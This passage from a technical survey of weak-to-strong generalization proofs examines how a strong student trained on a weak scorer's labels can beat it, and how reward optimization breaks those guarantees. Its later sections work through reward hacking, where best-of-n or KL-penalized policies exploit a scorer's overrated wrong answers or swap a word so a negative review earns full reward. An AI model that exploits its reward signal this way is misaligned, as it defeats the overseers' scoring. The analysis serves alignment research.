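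The last term is zero when the student can represent the truth and positive when the discarded part resembles the truth. It is 0.35 in the bottom row of the table. It is at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon\, d(s,w)}$, which is where the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the earlier bound comes from. The identity doesn't require realizability, but it requires a linear space, which is a stronger condition than convexity.

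A developer can measure the misfit without true labels, but needs them to measure the correction. Li and Cai construct two tasks with the same inputs, weak labels and students. In one, a student's squared error is 1 higher than its scorer's, and in the other it is 3 lower. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two tasks, so a developer needs at least a few trusted labels to tell whether the student has improved.

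Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they swapped the models, so that an eight-layer network labelled data for a two-layer one. The misfit then matched the accuracy the student lost. The reversal also occurred without a swap when they cut pretraining from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the small network had learned the better representation, so in this theory the "strong" model is the one with the better representation, whatever its size.

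### How closely gain followed misfit

For their synthetic tests, Charikar and colleagues used a random five-layer network as the true representation. They pretrained an eight-layer strong model and a two-layer weak one, then trained new linear final layers on each of 100 tasks. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, whether the strong model had the true representation or only a learned approximation. This also held when they added a nonlinear function after the final layer, which makes the class of functions non-convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

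They also predicted physical properties of molecules from three public datasets. The strong model was a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules, and the weak scorers were eight much smaller versions with little pretraining. The paper says the misfit accurately characterizes the gain, but the match in its tables is looser. Without the extra terms, the theorem limits the student's error to the scorer's error minus the misfit. The student's average error was above this limit in all 24 combinations of dataset and scorer, so the gain was always smaller than the misfit.

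The shortfall was small on the lipophilicity dataset, between 0.04 and 0.17 with student errors of about 1.1. On the solubility dataset, the limit was negative for four of the eight scorers, including one with a limit of −0.89 and a student error of 1.39. A squared error cannot be negative, and Charikar and colleagues conclude that the extra terms are not negligible on this dataset.

The limit was more useful for ranking. On two of the three datasets, the scorer with the lowest limit also produced the best student. On the third, the scorer with the lowest limit produced a student with an error of 5.0, while the best student had 3.8. But calculating the limit requires the scorer's true error, and anyone with the labels to measure that could measure the students' errors directly.

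### Classification and mixtures of final layers

Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy, for which the squared-distance proof does not work. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to all Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions built from a strictly convex function $\psi$:

$$B_\psi(p, q) = \psi(p) - \psi(q) - \langle \nabla\psi(q),\, p - q \rangle$$

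This is the gap at $p$ between $\psi$ and its tangent at $q$. Choosing $\psi(p) = \lVert p\rVert^2$ gives squared distance, and $\psi(p) = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$ gives KL divergence. Projections onto a convex set satisfy a Pythagorean inequality for any Bregman divergence, provided that the projected point is in the first position. For classification, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(y \Vert s) \le \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(y \Vert w) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(s \Vert w).$$

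Here $y$, $s$ and $w$ give probabilities for each answer. Cross-entropy differs from $\mathrm{KL}(y\Vert s)$ only by the entropy of the true probabilities, which training does not affect, so the theorem guarantees the same reduction in cross-entropy. It does not guarantee higher accuracy. The extension no longer requires squared loss but still assumes convexity and realizability.

It also requires the student to minimize reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(s \Vert w)$, whereas ordinary training on weak labels minimizes forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(w \Vert s)$.

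Convexity is a more serious problem in classification than in regression. A classifier passes its final layer's output through a sigmoid or softmax function to get probabilities, and the average of two such classifiers is generally not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by training a weighted mixture of $k$ final layers on the same representation. The inequality then holds with an extra error term of order $1/\sqrt k$ for two answers and $\sqrt{c/k}$ for $c$ answers. The student's probabilities must also stay away from 0 and 1, which a penalty on large weights can ensure, and the student must still be able to represent the truth.

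They tested mixtures of 100 final layers on four language datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model as the weak scorer and three larger GPT-2 models as students. Every student had a lower test loss than the scorer. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss, as the theory predicts. However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, while the theorem allows it to be larger only by up to the error term. They attribute much of this to the failure of realizability, since even students trained on correct labels kept a substantial loss. When they measured errors against the predictions of the best strong model instead of the correct labels, gain and misfit were closer. This supports the explanation, but it replaces the real task with one that the student can represent by construction.

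The tests left out a fifth dataset, of human preferences between chatbot answers. Earlier results on it were so noisy that no model seemed to do better than random guessing. This dataset is the closest to reward modelling, so the tests give little evidence about whether the inequality holds for reward models.

### The case for reverse KL

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently prove the same inequality for reverse KL in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, and argue that this loss suits unreliable labels better. Two cases with yes-or-no questions show the difference.

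| Weak scorer's probability of "yes" | Student's probability of "yes" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

When the scorer is undecided and the student is confident, forward KL penalizes the student heavily and pushes it towards the scorer's uncertainty, while reverse KL leaves it more freedom. When the scorer is confident and the student is undecided, reverse KL has the larger penalty. Reverse KL therefore helps if the scorer's confident answers are mostly right, but Yao and colleagues warn that it may amplify extreme noise in the labels.

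Their version for finite samples drops the realizability assumption but adds a term of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the bound. Its sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, faster than the $n^{-1/4}$ in the regression theorem. It still assumes a convex class of students. They justify this by pointing to linear final layers, but those layers no longer form a convex class once a softmax turns their outputs into probabilities.

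Yao and colleagues tested reward modelling on comparisons of chatbot answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. With GPT-2 models of four sizes, reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 settings. With reverse KL or reverse cross-entropy, the student matched or beat its scorer in 10 of the 12. The two exceptions show that the guarantee can fail when its assumptions do not hold. All the models were small by current standards.

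### Averaging over many possible scorers

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove both convexity and realizability. Their guarantee concerns averages over training runs, where both the scorer and the student vary from run to run. For squared loss it reads

$$\mathbb{E}(s-y)^2 \le \mathbb{E}(w-y)^2 - \mathbb{E}(s-w)^2 + 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(s-y)^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(s-m)^2}.$$

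The function $m$ is the average of all the weak scorers that could have produced this student, weighted by their probability. Xu and colleagues call it the posterior mean teacher. The last term bounds the cross term from step 4 of the projection proof, where convexity and realizability give it a favourable sign. Here, averaging over scorers replaces $w$ with $m$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds what remains. If the student's predictions equal $m$, the last term is zero and the student gains at least the misfit.

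For example, suppose that in every training run the scorer's labels equal the truth, plus a constant bias $b$, plus noise that differs between runs and has variance $\sigma^2$. A student that learns the truth plus $b$ matches the average scorer. The misfit is $\sigma^2$, and the student's error is $b^2$, compared with $b^2 + \sigma^2$ for the scorer. The student loses the noise but keeps the bias because all the scorers share it.

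This version also helps explain why larger students can do better. In a ridge regression example (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), Xu and colleagues prove that as the student grows, the extra term goes to zero while the misfit approaches a positive constant. So a larger student does not necessarily copy more of the scorer's error if its training procedure keeps it from fitting the noise.

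The bound is harder to apply than the original theorem. The student's unknown error appears on both sides of the inequality, developers generally cannot compute $m$, and a guarantee that holds on average does not rule out a loss with the one scorer a developer has. Xu and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of weak models could approximate $m$.

### Which errors the student inherits

Two scorers with the same error can produce students of different quality. In the two-input example with true values (1, 0), a scorer that gives (0.3, 0.4) has an error of 0.325, the same as the original scorer's. Its student learns (0.3, 0) and has an error of 0.245, about three times the original student's 0.08. The new student does worse because more of its scorer's error is on the first input, where the student can copy it.

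Li and Cai prove that this problem is general. When several scorers are available, even complete knowledge of the size of their errors and the correlations between them does not determine how good the students will be. If the most accurate mixture of scorers is used, the part of the student's error caused by the weak labels can be arbitrarily large relative to what the best mixture for the student would give. Li and Cai also show that when a student learns by projection onto a linear space, its squared error is $\varepsilon$ plus the average square of the scorer's error after the same projection, so only the part of the scorer's error that remains after the projection matters.

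Other linear learners, such as ridge regression, behave differently. Suppose the true value is 1, the scorer gives 2, and a heavy penalty makes the student learn half of any label it receives. The student would learn 0.5 from the correct label, but it learns the correct value of 1 from the weak label because the scorer's error cancels the student's bias.

### A student that fits the weak labels perfectly

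If the weak scorer's function is in $V$, the student reproduces the weak labels exactly, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. In the two-input example, adding a second feature that is 1 on the second input would let the student learn (0.6, 0.7), and the gain of 0.245 would disappear. The misfit theorems therefore depend on a limit to what the student can fit, just as the expansion theorems depend on robustness.

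This conclusion doesn't need convexity or realizability. The group that made the case for reverse KL also proved a bound in both directions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that for classifiers that give every answer a probability above zero,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(y\Vert s) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(y \Vert w)\,\big| \le C_1\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(w \Vert s)},$$

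with $C_1$ a positive constant. The student's gain can be no larger than the right-hand side, which is the square root of the training objective multiplied by a constant. Training that drives the objective to zero removes any possible gain. The bound applies in both directions, so a student with some remaining disagreement could also be worse than its scorer.

They tested this on the harmlessness comparisons by training students for more epochs, so that they fitted the weak labels more closely. The accuracy of the larger GPT-2 and Pythia students fell towards that of their scorers. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, fell below the 90.95% accuracy of GPT-2-Base, which had labelled its data.

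When the student trains only a linear final layer on a fixed representation, the misfit can stay positive no matter how many examples the student sees. Finetuning the whole network removes this limit, and a large network may be able to fit almost any set of weak labels. Any gain then depends on early stopping, penalties or the way training favours some functions over others, none of which the projection theorem describes.

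The theorem also implies that, in the two-stage route, a strong reward model trained by projection loses the weak scorer's errors that its features cannot express and keeps the rest, as the student in the example kept its 0.6 on the first input. A policy optimized against that reward model is therefore still exposed to all of the weak scorer's errors that the strong model was able to learn.

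## Proofs about learned features, and one where the student supplies the inputs

Another group of proofs uses simple models to study how training itself can produce the gain, for instance through early stopping or penalties. Some use linear regression, and others use random feature networks, whose first layer stays random while training changes only the output weights. In these models, the weak labels split into components along fixed features, and the student gains if it learns the correct components but not the mistaken ones.

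### How training filters the weak labels

Early stopping is the simplest filter. Gradient descent learns a feature faster when the inputs vary more along it. A student that starts at zero and trains for time $t$ learns a share $1 - e^{-vt}$ of the weak labels' component along a feature with variance $v$. With variances of 1 and 0.01 and $t = 5$, the shares are 99% and 5%. If the truth lies mostly along the first feature and the scorer's mistakes mostly along the second, the student learns most of the truth and few of the mistakes.

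*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses this effect for a weak scorer trained on the whole input distribution, so its errors come only from its small size. The student imitates the scorer's components up to the degree of the target function, while the student's other components barely move from their starting values. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) studied students with infinitely many features. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that early stopping is the only possible source of gain in that setting. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves a similar result for linear regression, where a student trained for fewer steps filters out noise in the scorer's minor components.

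A limited number of labels can have the same effect. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train both models to convergence without any penalty. In their linear case, the student beats the scorer exactly when the number of fresh, weakly labelled inputs falls in an intermediate range. Below that range the student lacks signal, and above it the student inherits the scorer's noise. When the student has more random features than the scorer, the amount of error it filters out depends on the number of labels or the number of student features, whichever is smaller.

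A student can also improve on its teacher while fitting every training label. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) connects this gain to benign overfitting, in which a model with far more parameters than examples reproduces its training labels, errors included, and still predicts well on new inputs. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs. It is consistent with the earlier result that a perfect fit removes the gain, because that result concerns a perfect fit over the whole distribution, not only the training examples.

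Two further accounts look at the features that the models share. Dong and colleagues (2025) assume Gaussian data and observe that finetuning changes a model in only a few directions. The student inherits the scorer's error in the directions they share and reduces it elsewhere, so a larger discrepancy between the models can help. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, similarly attribute the gain to the student's representation being able to express only a small part of the scorer's mistakes. They also give conditions under which the student can fit almost any weak labels on its training sample. Here too, the student doesn't influence which inputs are in the sample.

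### Bias, variance and the value of a scorer

The bias-variance analyses of 2026 split the weak scorer's error into bias, which remains after averaging over training samples, and variance, which changes from one sample to the next. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the student gains by approaching an average over possible scorers. Wu and colleagues use the distinction to study how fast the student's error falls as data grow. The scorer and the student are both random feature networks with a ridge penalty, and the student trains on fresh, independent inputs from the scorer's input distribution.

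A student cannot improve on the rate of an optimally tuned scorer. If the scorer is poorly tuned, a student with the right size and penalty can always improve on its rate when variance dominates the scorer's error, and sometimes when bias does. The student may reach the best possible rate even when the scorer's own error does not fall to zero.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, apply a similar decomposition to reward estimates. They bound the strong model's squared error by

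$$\left(\sqrt{\text{weak model's error}} + \sqrt{\text{misfit}}\right)^2.$$

With a weak error of 0.04 and a misfit of 0.01, the bound is 0.09. The bound is never below the weak model's error, so it cannot guarantee an improvement over the weak model. All three quantities are averages over outputs from the weak policy. Some of the tested pipelines then optimize a strong policy by reinforcement learning, and the bound does not cover that policy's outputs.

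A scorer's value is the accuracy of the student it trains, which can differ from the scorer's own accuracy because students filter errors. Li and Cai also calculate how many trusted labels a developer needs to choose between scorers. The number depends on how many directions of disagreement remain unresolved, which is at most nine for ten scorers, and does not depend on the size of the student's representation.

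Value here means accurate prediction on a fixed input distribution, so a scorer with high value could still produce a reward model that a policy can exploit. The analysis also excludes nonlinear finetuning.

### A student that learns the reward feature

The filtering proofs above take the student's features as given. Burns and colleagues found that finetuning the whole network worked better than training a new final layer, and suggested that full finetuning makes concepts from pretraining more salient. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this claim for reward models. Their proof is also the closest of these to reward optimization, because the strong model writes the outputs that the weak model scores.

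They represent a prompt and its response as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. The true reward is a sum over $K$ tasks:

$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \sigma_k(\theta_k^\top x)$$

The vector $\theta_k$ is the direction that matters for task $k$, and $\sigma_k$ maps the position along that direction to a reward. The task's weight is $\pi_k$. Task 1 is the target, which might be a specialized alignment criterion, and the other tasks might be broader capabilities. Under the reference distribution, $x$ is a standard Gaussian vector.

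For each task $k$, pretraining has given the strong model a subspace $V_k$ of dimension $s < d$ that contains $\theta_k$, but not $\theta_k$ itself. The strong model is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task, and each neuron has a direction $w$. Training has to turn the task-1 neurons towards $\theta_1$. The weak scorer is a small network that approximates the reward for task 1 alone, and its neurons already point almost exactly along $\theta_1$.

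Each training step handles one input.

1. Sample $x$ from the strong model's pretrained distribution $\mu$. With probability $\lambda$, close to 1, $x$ is a Gaussian vector inside $V_1$. Otherwise it belongs to another task's subspace.
2. Score $x$ with the weak scorer.
3. Clip the score to the range $\pm 1/\log d$.
4. Transform the clipped score $z$ into $y = z e^z$.
5. Update every neuron's direction by a gradient step that raises the strong network's own reward prediction for $x$ if $y$ is positive and lowers it if $y$ is negative. Then rescale the direction to length 1.

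The transformation speeds up the start of training. Under Gaussian inputs, any reward function is a sum of Hermite polynomials, a sequence of uncorrelated polynomials such as $t^2 - 1$ and $t^4 - 6t^2 + 3$. If the lowest degree in the target function is $p$, ordinary training pulls a neuron towards $\theta_1$ with a strength proportional to $a^{p-1}$, where $a$ is the neuron's current alignment with $\theta_1$. A useful random start has an alignment of about $1/\sqrt{s}$, or 0.09 for $s = 128$, so for $p = 4$ the pull is very small. Since $z e^z = z + z^2 + \dots$, the transformed score contains the square of the original score. For an even function, that square has a degree-2 component, which makes the pull proportional to $a$. In this example, the initial pull is then 128 times as strong, ignoring constants.

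The main theorem states that, with high probability, a constant fraction of the task-1 neurons reach an alignment of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ after

$$T = \tilde O\!\left(\max\left\{s^{3/2},\; s/\varepsilon,\; 1/\varepsilon^2\right\}\right)$$

steps, where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. For $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt{s}$, this is $s^{3/2}$. The count does not depend on $d$ except through logarithms, because nearly all inputs lie in $V_1$. The proof tracks a neuron's alignment and the part of its direction outside $V_1$. The alignment first grows by a constant factor per block of steps, and a lower learning rate then shrinks the part outside $V_1$. The exponent is 3/2 instead of 1 because the rare inputs from other tasks push neurons out of $V_1$ in sudden jumps, and the proof needs a smaller learning rate to control them.

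### Keeping the other features

The second result is that neurons for the other tasks lose at most a small amount of alignment with their own directions. This amount depends on $\varepsilon$, on how much the neurons initially overlap with $V_1$ and on training noise. The result requires each other task to have many more neurons than task 1, a smaller weight in the reward, or both. The target function must also be even. Otherwise the transformed score would contain a degree-1 component that pushes every neuron towards $\theta_1$ regardless of its task.

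Awano and Suzuki compare this with ordinary supervised finetuning, which they model as training on noisy true rewards for inputs from all $d$ dimensions. They prove that a constant fraction of the neurons for similar tasks then turn towards $\theta_1$ and lose their original feature. They also ran a simulation with $d = 1024$, $s = 128$ and two tasks whose directions had a correlation of 0.3. Weak supervision brought well-initialized task-1 neurons to an alignment of about 0.95 in 10,000 steps, while the alignment of task-2 neurons stayed at about 1.0. Under ordinary finetuning, task-2 neurons reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong direction, and the task-1 neurons had not converged after 20 million steps.

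Much of this advantage comes from the inputs and the transformation, not from the weakness of the labels, since a supervised learner given true rewards for inputs drawn from $\mu$ would also have to search only $s$ dimensions.

The student also surpasses the scorer in a narrower sense than in the 2023 experiments. On task 1, the theorem cannot guarantee an alignment error below the scorer's own, so it does not show that the student corrects the scorer there. The student surpasses the scorer by keeping the features of other tasks, about which the scorer has no information. This result covers feature directions but not reward predictions, because the proof leaves out the training of the output weights. Awano and Suzuki note that a standard method for that step would drive the other tasks' output weights to zero, because the weak scores carry no signal about those tasks.

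### Inputs the student generates and inputs it optimizes

In this model the strong student generates the inputs but does not optimize them. The distribution $\mu$ stays the same during training, so a developer could draw all $T$ inputs in advance, have the weak scorer label each one once, and get the same result. The procedure is therefore a form of fixed-label training. It corresponds to the first stage of the two-stage route, in which a strong reward model learns from scores on the starting policy's outputs.

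A high score changes the reward network, but it doesn't make similar outputs more likely, because the network's neurons don't affect the distribution $\mu$ in the model. The theorem also assumes that $\mu$ concentrates on the right task, meaning that the share of inputs from other tasks is small compared with $1/\sqrt{s}$, which is about 9% for $s = 128$. The simulation used 10%, slightly more than that.

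Clipping limits the influence of any single score. For $d = 1024$, the limit is about 0.144, and the transformed score stays between about −0.125 and 0.167. Before clipping, the proof divides the score by a power of $\log d$ so that Gaussian inputs rarely reach the limit.

Optimization would change this. Suppose the score along $\theta_1$ is $t^4 - 6t^2 + 3$, the function in the simulation up to a constant, and the policy shifts its outputs a distance $m$ along $\theta_1$. The average score becomes $m^4$, while the KL divergence from the starting policy is only $m^2/2$. At $m = 3$, these are 81 and 4.5. For any penalty coefficient $\beta$, the score outgrows the penalty as $m$ increases, so the penalized objective has no maximum. Clipping the score would restore a maximum, but the policy would then shift toward outputs at the clipping limit, which the proof treats as rare.

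If $\mu$ followed the score, several steps of the proof would need new arguments.

- The link between the scorer's average error and its error on sampled inputs. The proof assumes a small error under the reference distribution and transfers it to $V_1$ using properties of Gaussian vectors. An optimized policy would favour outputs that the scorer overrates, so the error would have to stay small under every distribution the policy reaches. The polynomial scorers in this model offer some protection, since a polynomial of fixed degree with a small average error cannot be far off at moderate distances. A language model used as a scorer has no such guarantee.
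- The strength and direction of the pull. The calculation that gives a pull proportional to $a$ relies on Hermite polynomials being uncorrelated, which holds for Gaussian inputs but generally not for inputs selected by score.
- Concentration on the target task. The step count and the result on other features both need almost all inputs to stay in $V_1$. A proof would have to show that the search for high scores does not lead the policy out of it.
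- The control of rare jumps. The proof bounds their cumulative effect with Doob's maximal inequality, a result about random processes that can also handle sampling that depends on earlier steps. The inequality could therefore survive, but only with bounds on the size and frequency of the jumps that hold for each new distribution.

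## Which assumptions fail when the student optimizes a score

The proofs described so far assume a student that fits labels on inputs it did not choose. Reward optimization breaks some of their assumptions but keeps others, such as the fixed weak scorer, because an output gets the same score whichever policy wrote it. The papers that prove the theorems do not test them in this setting, so the examples and derivations below are original unless a source is cited. When an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but this does not prove that optimization does harm.

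### One distribution of inputs

Lang et al. and Charikar et al. both measure every error under a single input distribution. Optimization changes that distribution, and a small example shows how much this can matter.

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 30% of the time. The weak scorer gives middling scores to the correct answers, low scores to wrong answers that make up 69% of the total, and the highest scores to the remaining 1%, which are also wrong. On the reference distribution, accepting every answer above a suitable cutoff classifies 99% of all answers correctly, and the scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 98.6% of the time.

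Best-of-n returns a correct answer if none of the n draws comes from the top-scoring 1% and at least one draw is correct. The first condition holds with probability $0.99^n$. Subtracting the cases in which every draw is a low-scoring wrong answer gives

$$P(\text{correct}) = 0.99^n - 0.69^n.$$

| n | Selected answer is correct | Scorer mislabels the selected answer | Scorer mislabels it, given that it is wrong |
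|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 7 | 86% | 7% | 48% |
| 8 | 87% | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 80% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | almost 100% |

Selection almost triples the success rate before the top-scoring wrong answers take over. The scorer's 99% accuracy predicts neither the rise nor the fall.

A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ produces the same pattern. Suppose the overrated wrong answers score 1, the correct answers 0.8 and the other wrong answers 0. The penalized optimum multiplies each group's share by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$ and renormalizes. As $\beta$ decreases, accuracy rises from 48% at $\beta = 1$ to 88% at 0.2, then falls to 80% at 0.1 and 35% at 0.05.

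Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. This is too broad, because the expected true reward can fall, rise and fall again. Suppose outputs are ranked by score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and the true reward is 1 for ranks below 0.10 and between 0.90 and 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true reward is then 0.19 at n = 1, 0.18 at n = 2 and 0.24 at n = 3, and it peaks at about 0.71 near n = 25 before falling. The proof counts the sign changes of a function that varies with n, but the theorem it relies on requires a fixed function. The 1%-30%-69% example does have a single peak, at n = 10.

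They also built a similar case from real text. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and scored them with a reward model. They defined the true reward as equal to that score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the score rose. Under best-of-n, the true reward increased at first and then declined as n grew. A softer rule, which picks one of the n responses at random, with higher scores more likely to be picked, did better. When score and true reward disagreed on only the top 5% of responses, the tuned soft rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. Tuning it requires a sample of true rewards, so a developer who has only the weak scorer cannot find the right setting.

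Choosing a better imperfect score does not, in general, rule out reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a score unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, over all stochastic policies, an imperfect score is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant.

Even a single, known change of distribution can require an extra assumption. Awano and Suzuki assume that every neuron of the scorer points almost exactly in the target direction, so that the scorer's small average error carries over to the subspace from which their strong model samples. If one neuron does not, the error on the subspace can be large, and their main bound fails.

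### An error rate below one half

The pseudolabel-correction theorem requires the scorer to be right about most inputs in each true class. In the example the classes are correct and wrong answers, and the cutoff supplies the weak labels. The scorer labels every correct answer correctly. Of the wrong answers that the starting policy writes, it mislabels 1 in 70. Among wrong answers selected by best-of-n, its error rate is

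$$\alpha_{\text{wrong}}(n) = \frac{1 - 0.99^n}{1 - 0.99^n + 0.69^n}.$$

This passes one half at n = 8 (last column of the table), while the error rate over all selected answers doesn't pass one half until n = 69. The success rate peaks at n = 10, so the theorem's condition fails while selection is still improving the answers.

The condition matters when a developer updates the strong reward model using answers from the optimized policy, labeled by the weak scorer. Suppose the developer uses only answers selected at n = 10, and a robust student must give all the wrong answers the same label because paraphrases connect them. Calling them wrong would contradict 80% of their weak labels, while calling them correct would contradict 20%. The student therefore learns to call them correct, repeating the scorer's mistakes instead of correcting them as it would if most of the labels were right.

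The proof requires mislabelled answers to have neighbours with correct labels. The same selection leaves few such neighbours, because low-scoring wrong answers make up only 2.4% of the selected answers at n = 10 and almost none at n = 100.

Mixing old and new answers fixes this part. When half the answers come from the starting policy and half are selected at n = 10, the scorer mislabels about 13% of the wrong ones, well below one half. But further optimization against the refreshed reward model changes the distribution again, so the developer would have to repeat the check.

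### A scorer that never abstains

Coverage expansion concerns inputs without a weak label. An optimizer needs a score for every output it compares, so it has to treat an abstention as some score. Discarding unscored outputs is equivalent to giving them the lowest score, and assigning them an average score rates them as mediocre. Either way, the student does not learn the right answer from labelled neighbours, as it does in the coverage-expansion theorem.

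Abstaining can still help for a different reason. If the scorer in the example abstained on exactly the 1% of answers that it overrates, and best-of-n discarded them, the selected answer would be correct with probability $1 - 0.7^n$, which is 97% at n = 10 and rises further with n. This requires a scorer that can identify the answers it overrates most. Abstaining on a random 1% of answers would not help.

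The nearest counterpart to coverage expansion in reward optimization is pessimism, which lowers the score of outputs that the scorer has little basis for judging. This steers selection away from those outputs instead of making the student reliable on them, as coverage expansion does. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) compares pessimism with best-of-n. It models outputs as Gaussian vectors with a linear true reward and proves bounds for both methods. It also proves that no selection method, even one that knows the true reward, gains more than $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations of that reward on average, or about 3 at n = 100.

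Coverage expansion applies to the first stage of the two-stage route. The weak scorer can abstain on some of the starting policy's outputs, and a strong reward model trained on the rest can score all of them. The theorem bounds the reward model's average error on the unlabeled outputs, provided those outputs have some weight in the reference distribution. An output the starting policy almost never writes adds almost nothing to that average, however inaccurate the reward model's score for it is.

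### A robust student and a fragile scorer

Both theorems of Lang and colleagues assume that the student gives similar inputs the same label. They do not assume this of the weak scorer, and their argument works only if the scorer sometimes gives similar inputs different labels. If it never did, no mislabelled review would have a correctly labelled neighbour in its class. The expansion would then be zero, and the bound on the student's error would be no better than the scorer's own error rate.

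This fragility helps a student trained on fixed labels, but a policy can exploit it when optimizing a reward. The measured expansion of 0.848 on the negative film reviews means that a large majority of the reviews the two-word rule wrongly labeled positive had a paraphrase it correctly labeled negative. The student learns from those pairs. A policy that the rule rewards for writing positive reviews can instead move from the correctly labeled review to the wrongly labeled one. It only has to replace "horrible" with "incredible" in a sentence about a burden, and the rule gives full reward to a review that is still negative.

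The direct route has no counterpart to the theorem's robust student, because no model there learns to give the two sentences the same label.

On the two-stage route, the strong reward model is a student in the theorem's sense, and a robust one would give both sentences the same score. But the relaxed version of the theorem requires only $\eta$-robustness, which lets up to a fraction $\eta$ of paraphrases get a different label. With $\eta = 0.1$, a search through n independently chosen paraphrases finds a different label with probability up to $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 65% for n = 10 and 99.5% for n = 50. Robustness on average over paraphrases is enough to bound the student's error on a fixed distribution, but the reward model must have almost no exceptions if a policy searches for them.

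### The closest fit

The misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues assumes that the student fits the weak labels as closely as it can. In the two-input example, with true values (1, 0) and weak labels (0.6, 0.7), the closest fit was (0.6, 0).

If the two inputs are instead two outputs that a policy can choose between, a policy that maximizes the weak score picks the second, which is worthless, while one that maximizes the strong reward model's score picks the first, which is the better output.

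The projection proof does not apply to reward maximization, which involves no projection. Training on fixed labels minimizes a distance, so it selects the function nearest to the weak labels. The expected score is linear in the policy's probabilities and does not measure distance from a target. Without a penalty, the policy therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, which here is the worthless one.

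A different inequality takes its place. Let $r$ be the true reward, $w$ the weak score, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest expected weak score. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r - w] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[w - r].$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the scorer underrates the best policy's outputs plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen policy's outputs. In the example, these amounts are 0.4 and 0.7, and the actual loss is 1. With the strong reward model's score in place of $w$, both policies choose the first output, so the two amounts are 0.4 and −0.4 and the loss is 0. The inequality does not include the average squared error, which the misfit theorem bounds.

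### A KL penalty restores the projection

With a KL penalty there is a target again. For a fixed prompt, let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and define the reweighted policy

$$\pi_w(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{w(y)/\beta}}{Z_w}, \qquad Z_w = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{w(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the exact solution of the penalized problem when the policy can be any distribution, although Khalaf and colleagues point out that sampling from it directly is impractical, because $Z_w$ sums over every possible output. It exists only if $Z_w$ is finite, which heavy-tailed errors in the score can prevent. Substituting the definition into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

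$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[w] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0) = \beta\log Z_w - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_w).$$

Because $\beta \log Z_w$ does not depend on $\pi$, the policy in a class that maximizes the penalized score is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_w)$. The optimized policy is therefore the projection of $\pi_w$ onto the class under the same reverse KL that Yao and colleagues use to train students.

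Their theorem concerns a classifier that assigns probabilities to $k$ answers. A policy is such a classifier if the prompt is the input and every possible output counts as an answer. The weak label for a prompt is then the whole distribution $\pi_w$. Optimization changes the probabilities of the outputs but not the distribution of prompts, so the assumption of a fixed input distribution holds again.

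Let $\pi_r$ be the starting policy reweighted by the true reward, which is the best policy under the penalty. If the class of policies is convex and contains $\pi_r$, the optimized policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\Vert\hat\pi) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\Vert\pi_w) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi_w).$$

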